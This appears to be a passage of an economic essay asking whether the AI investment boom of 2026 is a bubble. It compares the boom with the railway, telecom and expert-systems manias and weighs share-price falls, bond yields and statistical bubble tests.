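Most railway companies were more honest than Hudson's but still disappointed their owners, because investors had overestimated traffic. The companies hired "traffic takers" to count the people and goods already moving along a route. Suppose the traffic between two towns was worth £100,000 a year, enough to support one line. If three companies each counted that traffic correctly and built a line, all three would lose money because they would have to share it. Online advertising companies had the same problem in 2015, when each company's forecast was plausible but the forecasts could not all come true.

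Economic historians disagree about whether this was a bubble in the strict sense. Even at the peak, railway shares were no more expensive relative to their dividends than other companies' shares, so investors may simply have forecast dividends badly. Odlyzko thinks the forecast was inexcusable. He argues that for years investors ignored reliable figures showing that there would not be enough demand.

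Pástor and Veronesi argue that share prices fall when a successful technology spreads and its risks come to affect the whole economy. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, tested this explanation on the British Railway Mania by building a daily index of share prices for 1843 to 1850, and found little evidence for it. Their result weakens the support the model draws from American railways, for which there is much less price data.

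Britain's economy gained more from the railways than their shareholders did. The historian Gary Hawke estimated that doing without railways in 1865 would have cost Britain between 6% and 11% of its national income. But the mania was a wasteful way to build them. About a third of the approved mileage was never built, and the economist Mark Casson calculated that a well-planned network of 13,000 miles could have served the country about as well as the actual 20,000 miles did. Odlyzko (2016) doubts that any planner of the 1840s would have designed Casson's network. Hardly anyone then understood what railways would do to the economy, and he thinks central planning would probably have produced something even less efficient. So the railways give some support to the useful-overbuilding view, though less than its supporters usually claim.

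### The internet and telecom boom

The technology writer George Gilder promised in late 2000 that fibre-optic cable would change society "far more thoroughly than the computer age did", according to Bloomberg's *‘I Believe It’s a Bubble’* (2025). Such promises relied on a claim by executives at WorldCom, which ran one of the largest internet networks, that traffic was doubling every 100 days. This had been roughly true for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but by 1998 traffic was doubling about once a year. Over four years, traffic grows about 25,000-fold at the first rate and 16-fold at the second.

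Telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, in the five years after a 1996 law opened American telephone markets to competition. They spent about $100 billion of it on long-distance fibre in the United States. Digging the trench is the expensive part, so each builder laid many more strands than it needed. Engineers then learned to send dozens of colours of light down a single strand, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground. By 2002 less than 5% of the long-distance fibre was in use. Even with traffic doubling every year, filling the rest would have taken more than four years, and engineers kept raising the capacity.

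In the internet boom, much of the money came from people new to venture capital. Goldfarb and Kirsch calculate that venture capitalists with less than five years' experience made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000.

Telecom equipment makers kept their sales growing by lending to customers. By the end of 2000 Lucent had committed about $8 billion to such loans and guarantees, Nortel about $3 billion and Cisco about $2.4 billion. In 1998 Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that sold wireless internet connections to offices. Winstar spent the loans largely on Lucent's equipment and services. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend more, Winstar went bankrupt within weeks, and Lucent wrote off about $700 million. A bankruptcy judge later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't yet need so that Lucent could report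 the sales. The judge ordered Lucent to pay back $188 million.

Lucent's commitments came to about a quarter of its yearly revenue. Nvidia's shareholdings in its customers are of similar size relative to its revenue, not counting its guarantees to OpenAI and others. But Lucent's borrowers were much weaker than most of Nvidia's customers. Many of those borrowers had spent billions on networks and had almost no revenue.

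The Nasdaq index reached 5,132 in March 2000 and fell to 1,185 by September 2002, a loss of 77%, or $4.4 trillion. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, it did not regain its peak in inflation-adjusted terms until January 2018. Lucent's shares fell from $84 to less than $1. Nortel had made up more than a third of the value of the main Canadian share index, so its fall hurt Canadian pensions. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 after a huge accounting fraud.

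Investors who bought Cisco shares at their peak in March 2000 and held them were right about the company, but over the next 25 years they earned nothing except dividends. Cisco made the equipment that directed internet traffic, and that month it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Its shares closed as high as $80, about 220 times its yearly profit per share. They then lost almost 90% of their value and did not close above the old high until December 2025. By then, profit per share had risen about sevenfold, but investors were paying only about 31 times profit, so the share price was about the same.

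Amazon's shares took about ten years to regain their 1999 high, but by the end of 2025 they were worth roughly 40 times that high, a return of about 15% a year. Someone who split $1,000 equally in 1999 among Amazon and nine online shops that later failed would have had about $4,000 by then, a return of 5.5% a year. The S&P 500 with dividends returned about 8% a year over the same period.

The telecom bust had mixed effects on the economy. New owners bought bankrupt networks for a small fraction of what they had cost to build, and the cheap capacity helped make online video possible a few years later. Several hundred thousand telecom workers lost their jobs, but the 2001 recession was short. Quinn and Turner think the economic damage from a bust depends mainly on whether banks are heavily exposed. In 2001 most of the losses fell on shareholders and bondholders, and there was no banking crisis.

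### The expert-systems boom

An expert system was a program that applied a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if–then rules. The most famous was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980 to check customers' orders. One rule might add a second cabinet if the parts ordered would not fit in the first. By 1986 XCON was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Its success suggested that software could soon do the work of engineers, doctors and loan officers, which is close to what investors are promised today.

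The AI boom of the 1980s was small by later standards. According to the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, nearly every large American company had its own AI group, and the industry's sales grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The Japanese government funded a ten-year project to build a new generation of intelligent computers, and the American and British governments responded with their own programmes. Venture capitalists backed Symbolics and Lisp Machines, which sold computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. These computers often cost more than $70,000 each.

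In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had become fast enough to run Lisp, and cost much less. The same year, the Pentagon's research agency began to cut its spending on AI. Rule-based software lasted a little longer but was expensive to maintain. XCON had more than 6,000 rules by then, and Digital Equipment had to change about half of them each year as its products changed. Rule-based systems also failed badly on cases their developers had not foreseen.

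Lisp Machines went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993. By the end of 1993, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired. These failures did little damage to the economy because the hardware market was only about 0.01% of American output. The technology had also added little to the economy, though banks and insurers still use expert-system rules to approve payments and claims, in programs no longer called AI.

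This case is less relevant to AI in 2026 than its name suggests, because expert systems never did most of what their sellers promised, whereas current models already do a good deal of paid work. The collapse of the specialised hardware market is more relevant. Customers kept running Lisp programs but moved them to cheaper machines, so the specialised suppliers lost their market before customers had fully lost faith in the technology. Nvidia would face a milder version of this if customers could run the same models on Google's chips or on some cheaper general-purpose product.

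### How often booms end in a crash

Historians write about booms that crashed, so a list of famous cases makes a crash look inevitable. Few people mention Britain's railway mania of the 1830s, which was about half the size of the one in the 1840s. Railway shares collapsed in 1837, but the lines opened over the next few years and made money. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a huge, wildly speculative investment boom that was profitable for its investors. That success may have helped cause the disaster of the 1840s, because investors remembered that the doubters of 1837 had been wrong.

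*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) avoids this bias by defining a boom in advance. Its rule produced the 40 industry booms mentioned earlier, 21 of which crashed, meaning they fell by at least 40%. An industry needed at least ten listed companies to qualify. It also needed a gain over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump, and it could not be counted again for two years.

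Industries picked out by the rule returned zero on average over the next two years. Those that crashed lost 42% on average, which almost exactly cancelled the gains of the others. The market also returned about zero in the same periods. So Fama is right that a steep rise alone doesn't predict that an industry will do worse than the market. But it does predict a much higher risk of a crash than the usual 14% over two years.

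| Industry's return over two years, outright and beyond the market | Number of cases | Crashed within two years | Average return beyond the market over the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 3% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 1% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% |

The last two rows show poor returns for investors, but they rest on few cases, and the returns could be due to chance. The cases also overlap, and eight of the 21 crashes came from the boom of the late 1920s and the internet boom. Greenwood and colleagues found almost the same crash rate in 31 other countries, where 53 of 107 booms crashed.

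Someone who foresees a crash may still lose money by betting on it, because prices can keep rising first. In the industries that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average after the industry first met the rule, and peaked about six months later. Computer software met the rule three times. It gained another 128% in the two years after August 1978, and 42% after October 1992. After meeting the rule in March 1999, it rose 59% in eleven months and then crashed.

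Booms were more likely to end in a crash when share prices had become more volatile, when many companies in the industry were issuing new shares, when young companies' shares had risen more than old ones', and when the rise had been sudden rather than steady. In the American data, booming industries with fast-growing sales crashed about as often as the rest, though sales growth had some predictive value abroad. This matters for AI because growing revenue is the usual reply to talk of a bubble.

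The new share issues of 2026 are a modest warning of this kind. Greenwood and colleagues count a company as an issuer if it increases its number of shares by at least 5% in a year. Anthropic's November share sales easily meet that threshold. Alphabet's plan to raise $80 billion does not, because that equals only about 2% of the company's value. The odds in the table also apply only to industries whose shares have risen that far, and large gains at two or three companies don't mean the whole industry has. This year's slump in chip shares was too small to count as a crash under this rule.

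### Which technologies produce bubbles

Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations, chosen for their economic importance whether or not anyone had speculated on them, and then tested their four conditions on 30 more recent ones. Many important technologies had no bubble, including polyester, the laser and insulin. Insulin transformed the treatment of diabetic children within a few years of its discovery, but established drug makers produced it, so ordinary investors could not buy shares in a company that depended on insulin alone.

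Radio differed from insulin in three ways. Anyone could hear a broadcast and imagine radio's future, nobody knew whether the money would come from making sets, running stations or selling transmitters, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was the obvious share to buy. RCA's share price rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that the shares, adjusted for dividends, did not return to their 1929 price until the 1960s. By then the company earned most of its money from television.

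It is harder to tell whether speculation drove the price of telephone shares. In 1879 the Bell company struggled to sell its shares at $50. Within months it had settled its dispute with Western Union, its strongest rival, and sold the last of them at $600. A speculative mania might explain the rise, but investors may also have sensibly judged that the main threat to Bell had gone. By the summer of 1884 the shares of Bell's successor had lost half their value in little more than a year, perhaps because of lawsuits over Bell's patents. The Supreme Court upheld those patents a few years later, and after that investors knew who would profit from the telephone.

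Nobody holds a patent of that kind on language models, and open-weight developers catch up within months, so uncertainty about who will profit from AI is likely to last. The same kind of uncertainty was behind the widest speculation in the sample. But the four conditions predict individual cases poorly. Some technologies in the book's main survey should have had bubbles, by its own scoring, but did not.

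*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018) gives a much higher rate. It examined the share prices of the companies behind 51 major innovations between 1825 and 2000 and identified bubbles in 73% of cases. It looked only at companies with traded shares and defined a bubble as a rapid rise followed by a fall. Goldfarb and Kirsch use a stricter definition and include inventions that the public could not invest in. The 73% is therefore closer to the right figure for a technology like AI, which already has listed companies devoted to it, though it counts many falls that left shareholders with a profit. The study's publisher, INFORMS (2018), advised innovating companies in a press release to welcome such bubbles, because they can raise money on better terms while prices are high. If Anthropic's price in November was too high, its existing owners gained in this way at the buyers'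 expense.

### How AI compares

| | Railways, 1840s | Internet and telecom, 1995–2002 | Expert systems, 1980s | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits of the leading firms | High dividends on the old lines, little on the new ones | High at Cisco, large losses at most online shops and new networks | Small and brief | Very high at Nvidia; labs near break-even or making losses |
| Debt | Mostly shares, paid for in instalments | Heavy, especially among new networks | Little | Rising fast, mostly from strong companies |
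| Lifetime of the assets | Many decades | Decades for fibre, a few years for electronics | A few years | About five years for chips, 20 for buildings |
| Speed of adoption | Passenger journeys about tripled from 1843 to 1850 | Americans online rose from 14% of adults in 1995 to about half in 2000 | Many large firms tried it, few relied on it | Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold in a year |
| Concentration | Hundreds of companies | Top ten companies about a quarter of the S&P 500 | Negligible in the share market | Seven companies about a third of the S&P 500 |

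AI's supporters most often compare it with earlier technologies on speed of adoption, which has little bearing on what shareholders earn. Passengers took to the railways and Americans to the internet about as fast as anyone could reasonably have hoped, but investors in the tracks and cables still lost money because capacity grew faster than the traffic needed to pay for it. The excited language, famous investors and similar price charts are also superficial similarities, since they were present in the 1830s, when railway investors made money.

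AI chips wear out much sooner than railways or fibre, so a glut of them should be much shorter than the telecom glut. Suppose customers need only half of the computing that exists, and their needs stop growing. If chips last five years and the installed ones are of all ages, a fifth wear out each year, and the excess is gone in two and a half years. With fibre that lasts 25 years, it would take more than twelve. A glut of chips that began now would last longer than two and a half years, because most of the chips are new. The shorter glut is some comfort to the owners of data centres, but while it lasted, Nvidia's customers would need hardly any new chips.

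Profits at the leading firms are the strongest reason to think that AI is not a repeat of 2000. Cisco's buyers paid 220 times profit, while Nvidia's pay about 18 times the next year's expected profit. Nvidia could not lose most of its value through a lower multiple alone, as Cisco did, but it could if its profits fell sharply. Charlotte Brontë's railway shares cost 24 times their dividend at their peak, and the dividend then shrank by about three-quarters or more. Nvidia's profits depend on a few customers' spending plans, as her dividend depended on the line having no rivals. Anthropic is closer to Cisco, or to eToys, since its price makes sense only if it makes a large profit later.

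The concentration of the AI boom in a few companies could worsen a downturn or limit it. Nortel's fall pulled down a national share index, and a fall in AI shares would reach almost everyone who saves through an index fund. But a handful of rich companies can stop building within a few months if demand weakens. The railway companies of the 1840s had hundreds of separate boards, each with a half-built line and a legal claim on its shareholders for the money to finish it, and they went on laying track for years after the market had turned. The large cloud companies can stop their purchases more easily, except where they or the labs have signed long leases or agreed to minimum payments. Those commitments are the closest equivalent in the AI boom to the instalments that railway shareholders still owed.

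How far losses spread depends on debt. When the telecom companies failed, their lenders and suppliers lost money too, and the large companies building AI are moving closer to that position as they borrow more. They are still much stronger borrowers than the telecom companies were in 2000, so those most at risk are more likely to be small data-centre developers, firms that rent out chips, and their lenders.

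## What price swings, interest rates and bubble tests show

Past booms give only rough odds of a crash, and it will take years of accounts to learn whether AI companies earn as much as their prices imply. Meanwhile, investors change those prices every day. If the prices are based on careful forecasts, they should move about as much as the forecasts do. Bond prices should also reflect any large increase in growth that investors expect.

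### Sudden falls and the news behind them

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing about $590 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. A week earlier DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek said the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million, and investors feared that labs would need far fewer chips.

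The table compares that day with the falls on 5 November and 4 December 2026. The November figures come from Stanciuc (2026), *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, and the December figures come from Xinhua.

| Day | News | S&P 500 | Nvidia | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | A cheap Chinese model | −1.5% | −17.0% | 4.63% to 4.53% |
| 5 November 2026 | Votes to limit data centres | −4.4% | −9.3% | 4.90% to 4.84% |
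| 4 December 2026 | OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's late report | −1.5% | −7.8% | 5.08% to 5.02% |

The Treasury yield, the return on American government bonds, fell on all three days, which by itself should have raised share prices. So investors must have lowered their profit forecasts or demanded a larger reward for risk.

Justifying the fall in Nvidia's share price in 2025 required a very pessimistic profit forecast. If the company had been heading for a profit of $100 billion a year, and cheap models had halved that for five years with no harm afterwards, the lost profit would have been worth about $190 billion at a 10% discount rate. That is a third of the market value Nvidia lost. To justify the whole fall, investors had to expect profits 17% lower in every future year than they had before, or a one-in-six chance that the business would collapse. Neither was absurd that week, but cheaper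 AI could also lead customers to buy more of it. By mid-2026 Nvidia's annualised revenue was nearly three times its revenue in the year to January 2025.

The timing of that fall is harder to justify. DeepSeek had published its cost figure in December and R1 on 20 January, so investors had four trading days to react before they sold. Over the weekend before the fall, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and the story spread widely. The delay supports the speculation view only modestly, because experts also needed time to work out what the model meant.

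Investors reacted late again in November 2026. On the 3rd, American voters backed candidates and ballot measures that would limit data centre construction. Share prices rose the next day and did not fall until the 5th. The Nasdaq-100 then lost about $2.3 trillion, roughly twice what the large cloud companies are expected to spend in 2027.

Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, quotes Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, who estimated that companies would abandon at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States and that up to 20% could face a much longer wait for permission. If Nvidia lost 10% of its sales for three years, it would lose about a third of a year's profit, or less than 2% of its value at 18 times profit. If opposition kept its sales 10% lower forever, it would be worth 10% less, which is close to what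 it lost that day. The second case is pessimistic because companies can build abroad, and Meta's president said that every large cloud company was considering it.

Ives also expected growth in technology companies' capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029, and this earlier peak could matter more. Suppose investors expected a chip maker's profit to grow by 40%, 30% and 20% over three years and by 4% a year after that. If they cut their forecasts for the second and third years to 15% and 10%, the company's value drops by 18% at a 10% discount rate. Shares in AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, fell 17.3%.

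Shares in the companies that own the most data centres fell much less. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost 2% to 4%, perhaps because their existing sites become more valuable if nobody can easily build new ones. The same effect should have helped CoreWeave, but its shares fell 9.8%, probably because it has large debts and depends on expanding.

Part of the fall may have been unrelated to profits. The VIX, which measures the volatility investors expect in the S&P 500, rose by more than 65%. If the gap between the return investors demand and the growth they expect was 4 percentage points, widening it to 4.2 would lower share prices by almost 5%. Nobody can measure the gap that precisely, so Fama's argument applies to a single day as well as to a boom.

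By 27 November, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite were on track for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). Reuters attributes the losses to fear of tougher AI regulation after the Democrats' election victory and the prospect of continued high interest rates. This was less alarming than it sounds, because the S&P 500 had not lost as much as 1% in any November from 2009 to 2025. On 27 November the index was less than 1% below its 5 November close, after falling further in between.

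Interest rates matter more over months than on any of these days. CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026) links a fall on 15 October to fears that rising rates would hurt investment in AI. The earlier calculation assumed that investors in 2031 would value Anthropic at 25 times its profit. If they want a return of 11% a year instead of 10%, and still expect profits to grow by 6% a year after 2031, the multiple drops to 20. The lower multiple and the heavier discounting up to 2031 together cut the company's value today by about 24%, with no change in its expected profits.

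### OpenAI's missed target

The fall on 4 December followed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter, which would put the target at around $62 billion. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that poor reviews of OpenAI's latest model were partly to blame and that rivals were gaining customers. OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing rapidly. It declined to explain how it calculates annualised revenue.

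The slowdown is serious for OpenAI, which expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. It has about $130 billion left, according to a person familiar with its finances, but is struggling to raise another $20 billion even after lowering its asking valuation.

Nvidia's direct loss is small, though its shares fell 7.8%. Even if OpenAI would have spent all of the missing $12 billion on Nvidia's chips, the lost sales would equal only about 3% of Nvidia's yearly revenue. Nvidia has also guaranteed $105 billion of OpenAI's rent. If the chance of having to pay all of it rose by ten percentage points, Nvidia's expected cost would rise by $10.5 billion, well under 1% of its value.

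The news site Semafor also reported that day that Nvidia would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report. The day before, senators had questioned Huang about advanced chips that ended up in China. He had returned as chief executive about two weeks after resigning. Nobody can say how much of the 7.8% each piece of news caused.

SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, is a better guide to the effect of the revenue report. Its shares went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day of Tokyo trading, a 19% drop from the higher price, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). That drop is similar in size to the revenue shortfall, but OpenAI is only one of SoftBank's holdings, so investors probably lowered their estimate of OpenAI's value by more than 20%. SoftBank's debts magnify the effect of changes in its assets' value on its share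 price.

Anthropic's shares hardly moved. They should have fallen too if investors had concluded that customers want less AI, so investors seem to have thought that OpenAI was losing business to competitors. Most companies in the S&P 500 rose that day, which suggests that investors were revising their forecasts for AI suppliers rather than becoming more cautious about shares in general.

AI shares had already fallen on 8 October after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than investors believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). OpenAI publishes no accounts, so a single leaked figure can greatly change outsiders' forecasts. Large reactions to small pieces of news are therefore weaker evidence of speculation for OpenAI than for a company with regular accounts.

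### Why a coming boom should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look for investors' beliefs about AI in the bond market. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now. People who expect AI to have killed everyone by then have none. In both cases fewer people lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. The standard formula, with a term added for the risk of extinction, is

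R = ρ + γg + m

where R is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth of their consumption, m is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal as people get richer.

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, R is 3%. Chow and colleagues define a boom as growth of more than 30% a year. Growth of 30% would raise R to 31%. Even a one-in-five chance that such growth begins now and lasts ten years would raise the real yield on a ten-year bond from 3% to about 5.1%. A one-in-five chance of extinction within the ten years would raise it from 3% to about 5.3%.

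Share prices are a worse gauge of this. Extinction would make shares worthless, while a boom would raise companies' profits but also the rate at which investors discount them, so nobody can tell in advance whether prices should rise or fall.

The test works only if interest rates follow expected growth. Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-protected bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later economic growth, and found that higher real rates came before faster growth over 10, 15 and 20 years. Two decades of American data contain only two ten-year periods that don't overlap, so this evidence is weaker than the number of points on their charts suggests. They found the same link using professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries, which is more convincing.

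In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates for 30 to 50 years ahead were low, and concluded that either AI of this kind was decades away or the market was badly wrong. In a March 2026 interview for the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

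AI share prices don't require growth anywhere near 30%. By the earlier estimate, $1.5 trillion of yearly AI revenue would add 1.9 percentage points a year to American growth for five years if every replaced worker found another job. With γ at 1, that extra growth raises the real yield on a ten-year bond by about one point. If the replaced workers found no new jobs, output would not grow any faster and the formula would predict no rise in the yield. The AI companies would still collect the same revenue. Low interest rates are therefore evidence against a boom in output, but not against high profits for AI companies.

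### How bonds react to new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested the idea around AI model releases, when investors learned something about AI. Their first version covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 revision covers 30, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. For each release, they added up the changes in government bond yields from 15 or 30 trading days before it to the same number of days after. They included the earlier days because outside experts often try a model before its release.

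Bond yields fell after new AI models came out, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so investors were paying more for safe bonds. A summary by MIT Sloan wrongly reports that bond prices fell.

To check whether the falls were due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked 30 random trading days, spread over the years in the same proportions as the real releases, and measured the changes around them. They did this 5,000 times. Over the shorter window, and after allowing for the number of bonds they tested, falls as large as the real ones had about a 4% probability of arising by chance. Over the longer window, the probability was 13%, which is not strong evidence.

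They then used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to sort the releases into two groups. Forecasters moved their expected date for general artificial intelligence closer at the time of 17 releases and pushed it back at the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around releases in the first group. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares barely responded to either group.

If the formula is right, these results mean that good news about AI makes investors expect less growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average AI release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Investors who believed in an AI boom should have pushed yields up.

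However, the total effect is suspiciously large. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculates that the releases in the first version would have lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, when those yields averaged about 4.25%. The same arithmetic for 30 releases gives roughly three points. It is hard to believe that the ten-year yield, a little over 4% at the end of 2025, would have been about 7% if the labs had released nothing.

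Björkegren added open-weight models and examined 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, so the average effect was close to zero. Investors might expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or other news may have come out around the same dates. Björkegren found no difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that pushed it back, whereas Andrews and Farboodi later found one. With so few releases, careful studies can easily disagree.

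Falling yields might be compatible with a boom. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by economist Caleb Maresca, who models an economy in which AI can do most human work. Growth increases from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. At a discount rate of 20%, $100 due in ten years is worth $16 today, compared with $39 at 10%. AI companies in that economy would need enormous profits to justify even their present prices. Lower yields would also follow from Caballero's argument that AI's gains go to wealthy people who save most of them.

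### What a 5% Treasury yield means

The ten-year yield was 5.02% on 4 December 2026, high by the standards of the past two decades. Most of that is compensation for inflation. American consumers expected prices to rise by 3.5% over the next year, partly because the war with Iran had pushed up the price of oil. The real yield would be about 1.5% if investors expected inflation to average 3.5% over the ten years, and about 2.5% if they expected it to average 2.5%. With the values of ρ and γ used above, both real yields correspond to ordinary growth of 0.5% to 1.5% a year.

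The Federal Reserve also influences the yield, because investors can make a series of short-term loans over ten years instead of buying a ten-year bond. On 4 December traders saw a roughly 95% chance that the Fed would raise its rate the following week and expected two more rises in 2027. The ten-year yield fell from 5.07% to 5.01% after that morning's weak jobs report, as traders became less worried about further rises.

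Comparing short and long bonds removes much of this influence. The two-year yield was 4.8%. Together, the two yields imply that investors were willing to lend for the years from late 2028 to late 2036 at about 5.1% a year, only slightly more than for the two years before. If many of them had expected explosive growth in the early 2030s, they should have demanded a much higher rate for those years.

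The yield cannot rule out the smaller surge that AI share prices need, because it also depends on inflation, government debt and the companies' own borrowing for data centres, which could easily hide one extra percentage point of growth. The companies' capital spending suggests faster growth than bonds do. Wachter and Wachter infer investors' expectations from this spending at the largest technology firms and, according to Andrews and Farboodi, find that it implies high expected growth with great uncertainty.

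### Tests for explosive prices

Statisticians' tests for explosive prices need no forecast of profits or interest rates. The analyst uses a regression to find the numbers that best fit

price today = μ + δ × price yesterday + recent changes + chance

where μ is a constant and the price is explosive if δ is above one. At 1.002, for example, the price grows by about 0.2% a day, or 65% in a year of 250 trading days.

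Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu turned this into a method for dating bubbles in 2011. They repeat the regression, adding one more day of prices each time. The bubble starts when the result rises above a threshold and ends when it drops back below.

Sarkar and Wells applied a corrected version to the daily prices of 12 companies, six large technology firms and six semiconductor and AI infrastructure firms. The original method assumes that chance moves a share by about the same amount in all periods. But AI shares are more volatile in some months than in others, and a few large rises in a volatile month can look like explosive growth. Sarkar and Wells therefore measure δ against the share's average volatility so far, and set the threshold using simulated prices whose volatility changes. They use a different threshold for the end of an episode because prices behave differently after a long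 rise.

For 2022 to 2026, the original method finds a bubble in 11 of the 12 companies, while the corrected method finds a bubble in only 6.

| Company | Explosive period |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC | From September 2025, unfinished in early 2026 |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, unfinished in early 2026 |
| Micron (memory chips) | From October 2025, unfinished in early 2026 |

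Palantir and Broadcom had shorter episodes, and Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had no lasting ones. The same test finds a bubble in the Nasdaq Composite from April 1995 to September 2000, but no explosive behavior between 2020 and 2026. This is some evidence that the AI boom has been narrower than the internet boom.

The dates are imprecise. Elsewhere, Sarkar and Wells say Nvidia's episode ran from January to August 2024. When they estimated δ for the whole period since 2022, they could rule out a value of one only for Micron. In simulations with known bubbles, the test found 64% to 98% of them, depending on when the bubble began and how long it lasted.

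The test's threshold is also low. With 1,000 days of prices, the test signals a bubble when δ exceeds about 1.0007. A price that rises smoothly by 19% a year has a δ of that size, and such a rise is reasonable for many growing companies for a few years.

Nvidia illustrates Wang and Chen's objection that fast-growing profits can produce the same price curve as a bubble. Its shares rose about eightfold between January 2023 and November 2024, from $18 to $147, while its yearly profit rose about seventeenfold between the financial years that ended in January 2023 and January 2025. Its shares did not crash when the episode "ended" in September 2024. Two years later the company was worth a record $5.7 trillion, about twice its value in September 2024.

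The test can also miss a bubble. In Blanchard and Watson's reasoning, the excess price has to keep growing, so it would eventually raise δ above one. But the resale premium in Harrison and Kreps's model can stay the same for years, and a share that always costs 20% too much has the same δ as one that is fairly priced.

Phillips, Wu and Yu dealt with part of this problem by also running the test on dividends. In the 1990s the Nasdaq's prices were explosive but its dividends were not, which is better evidence of a bubble than explosive prices alone. Dividends are little help with AI companies. Anthropic, for example, pays none, and any large profits lie in the future. An analyst could use profit forecasts instead, but during a boom forecasters may be as optimistic as investors.
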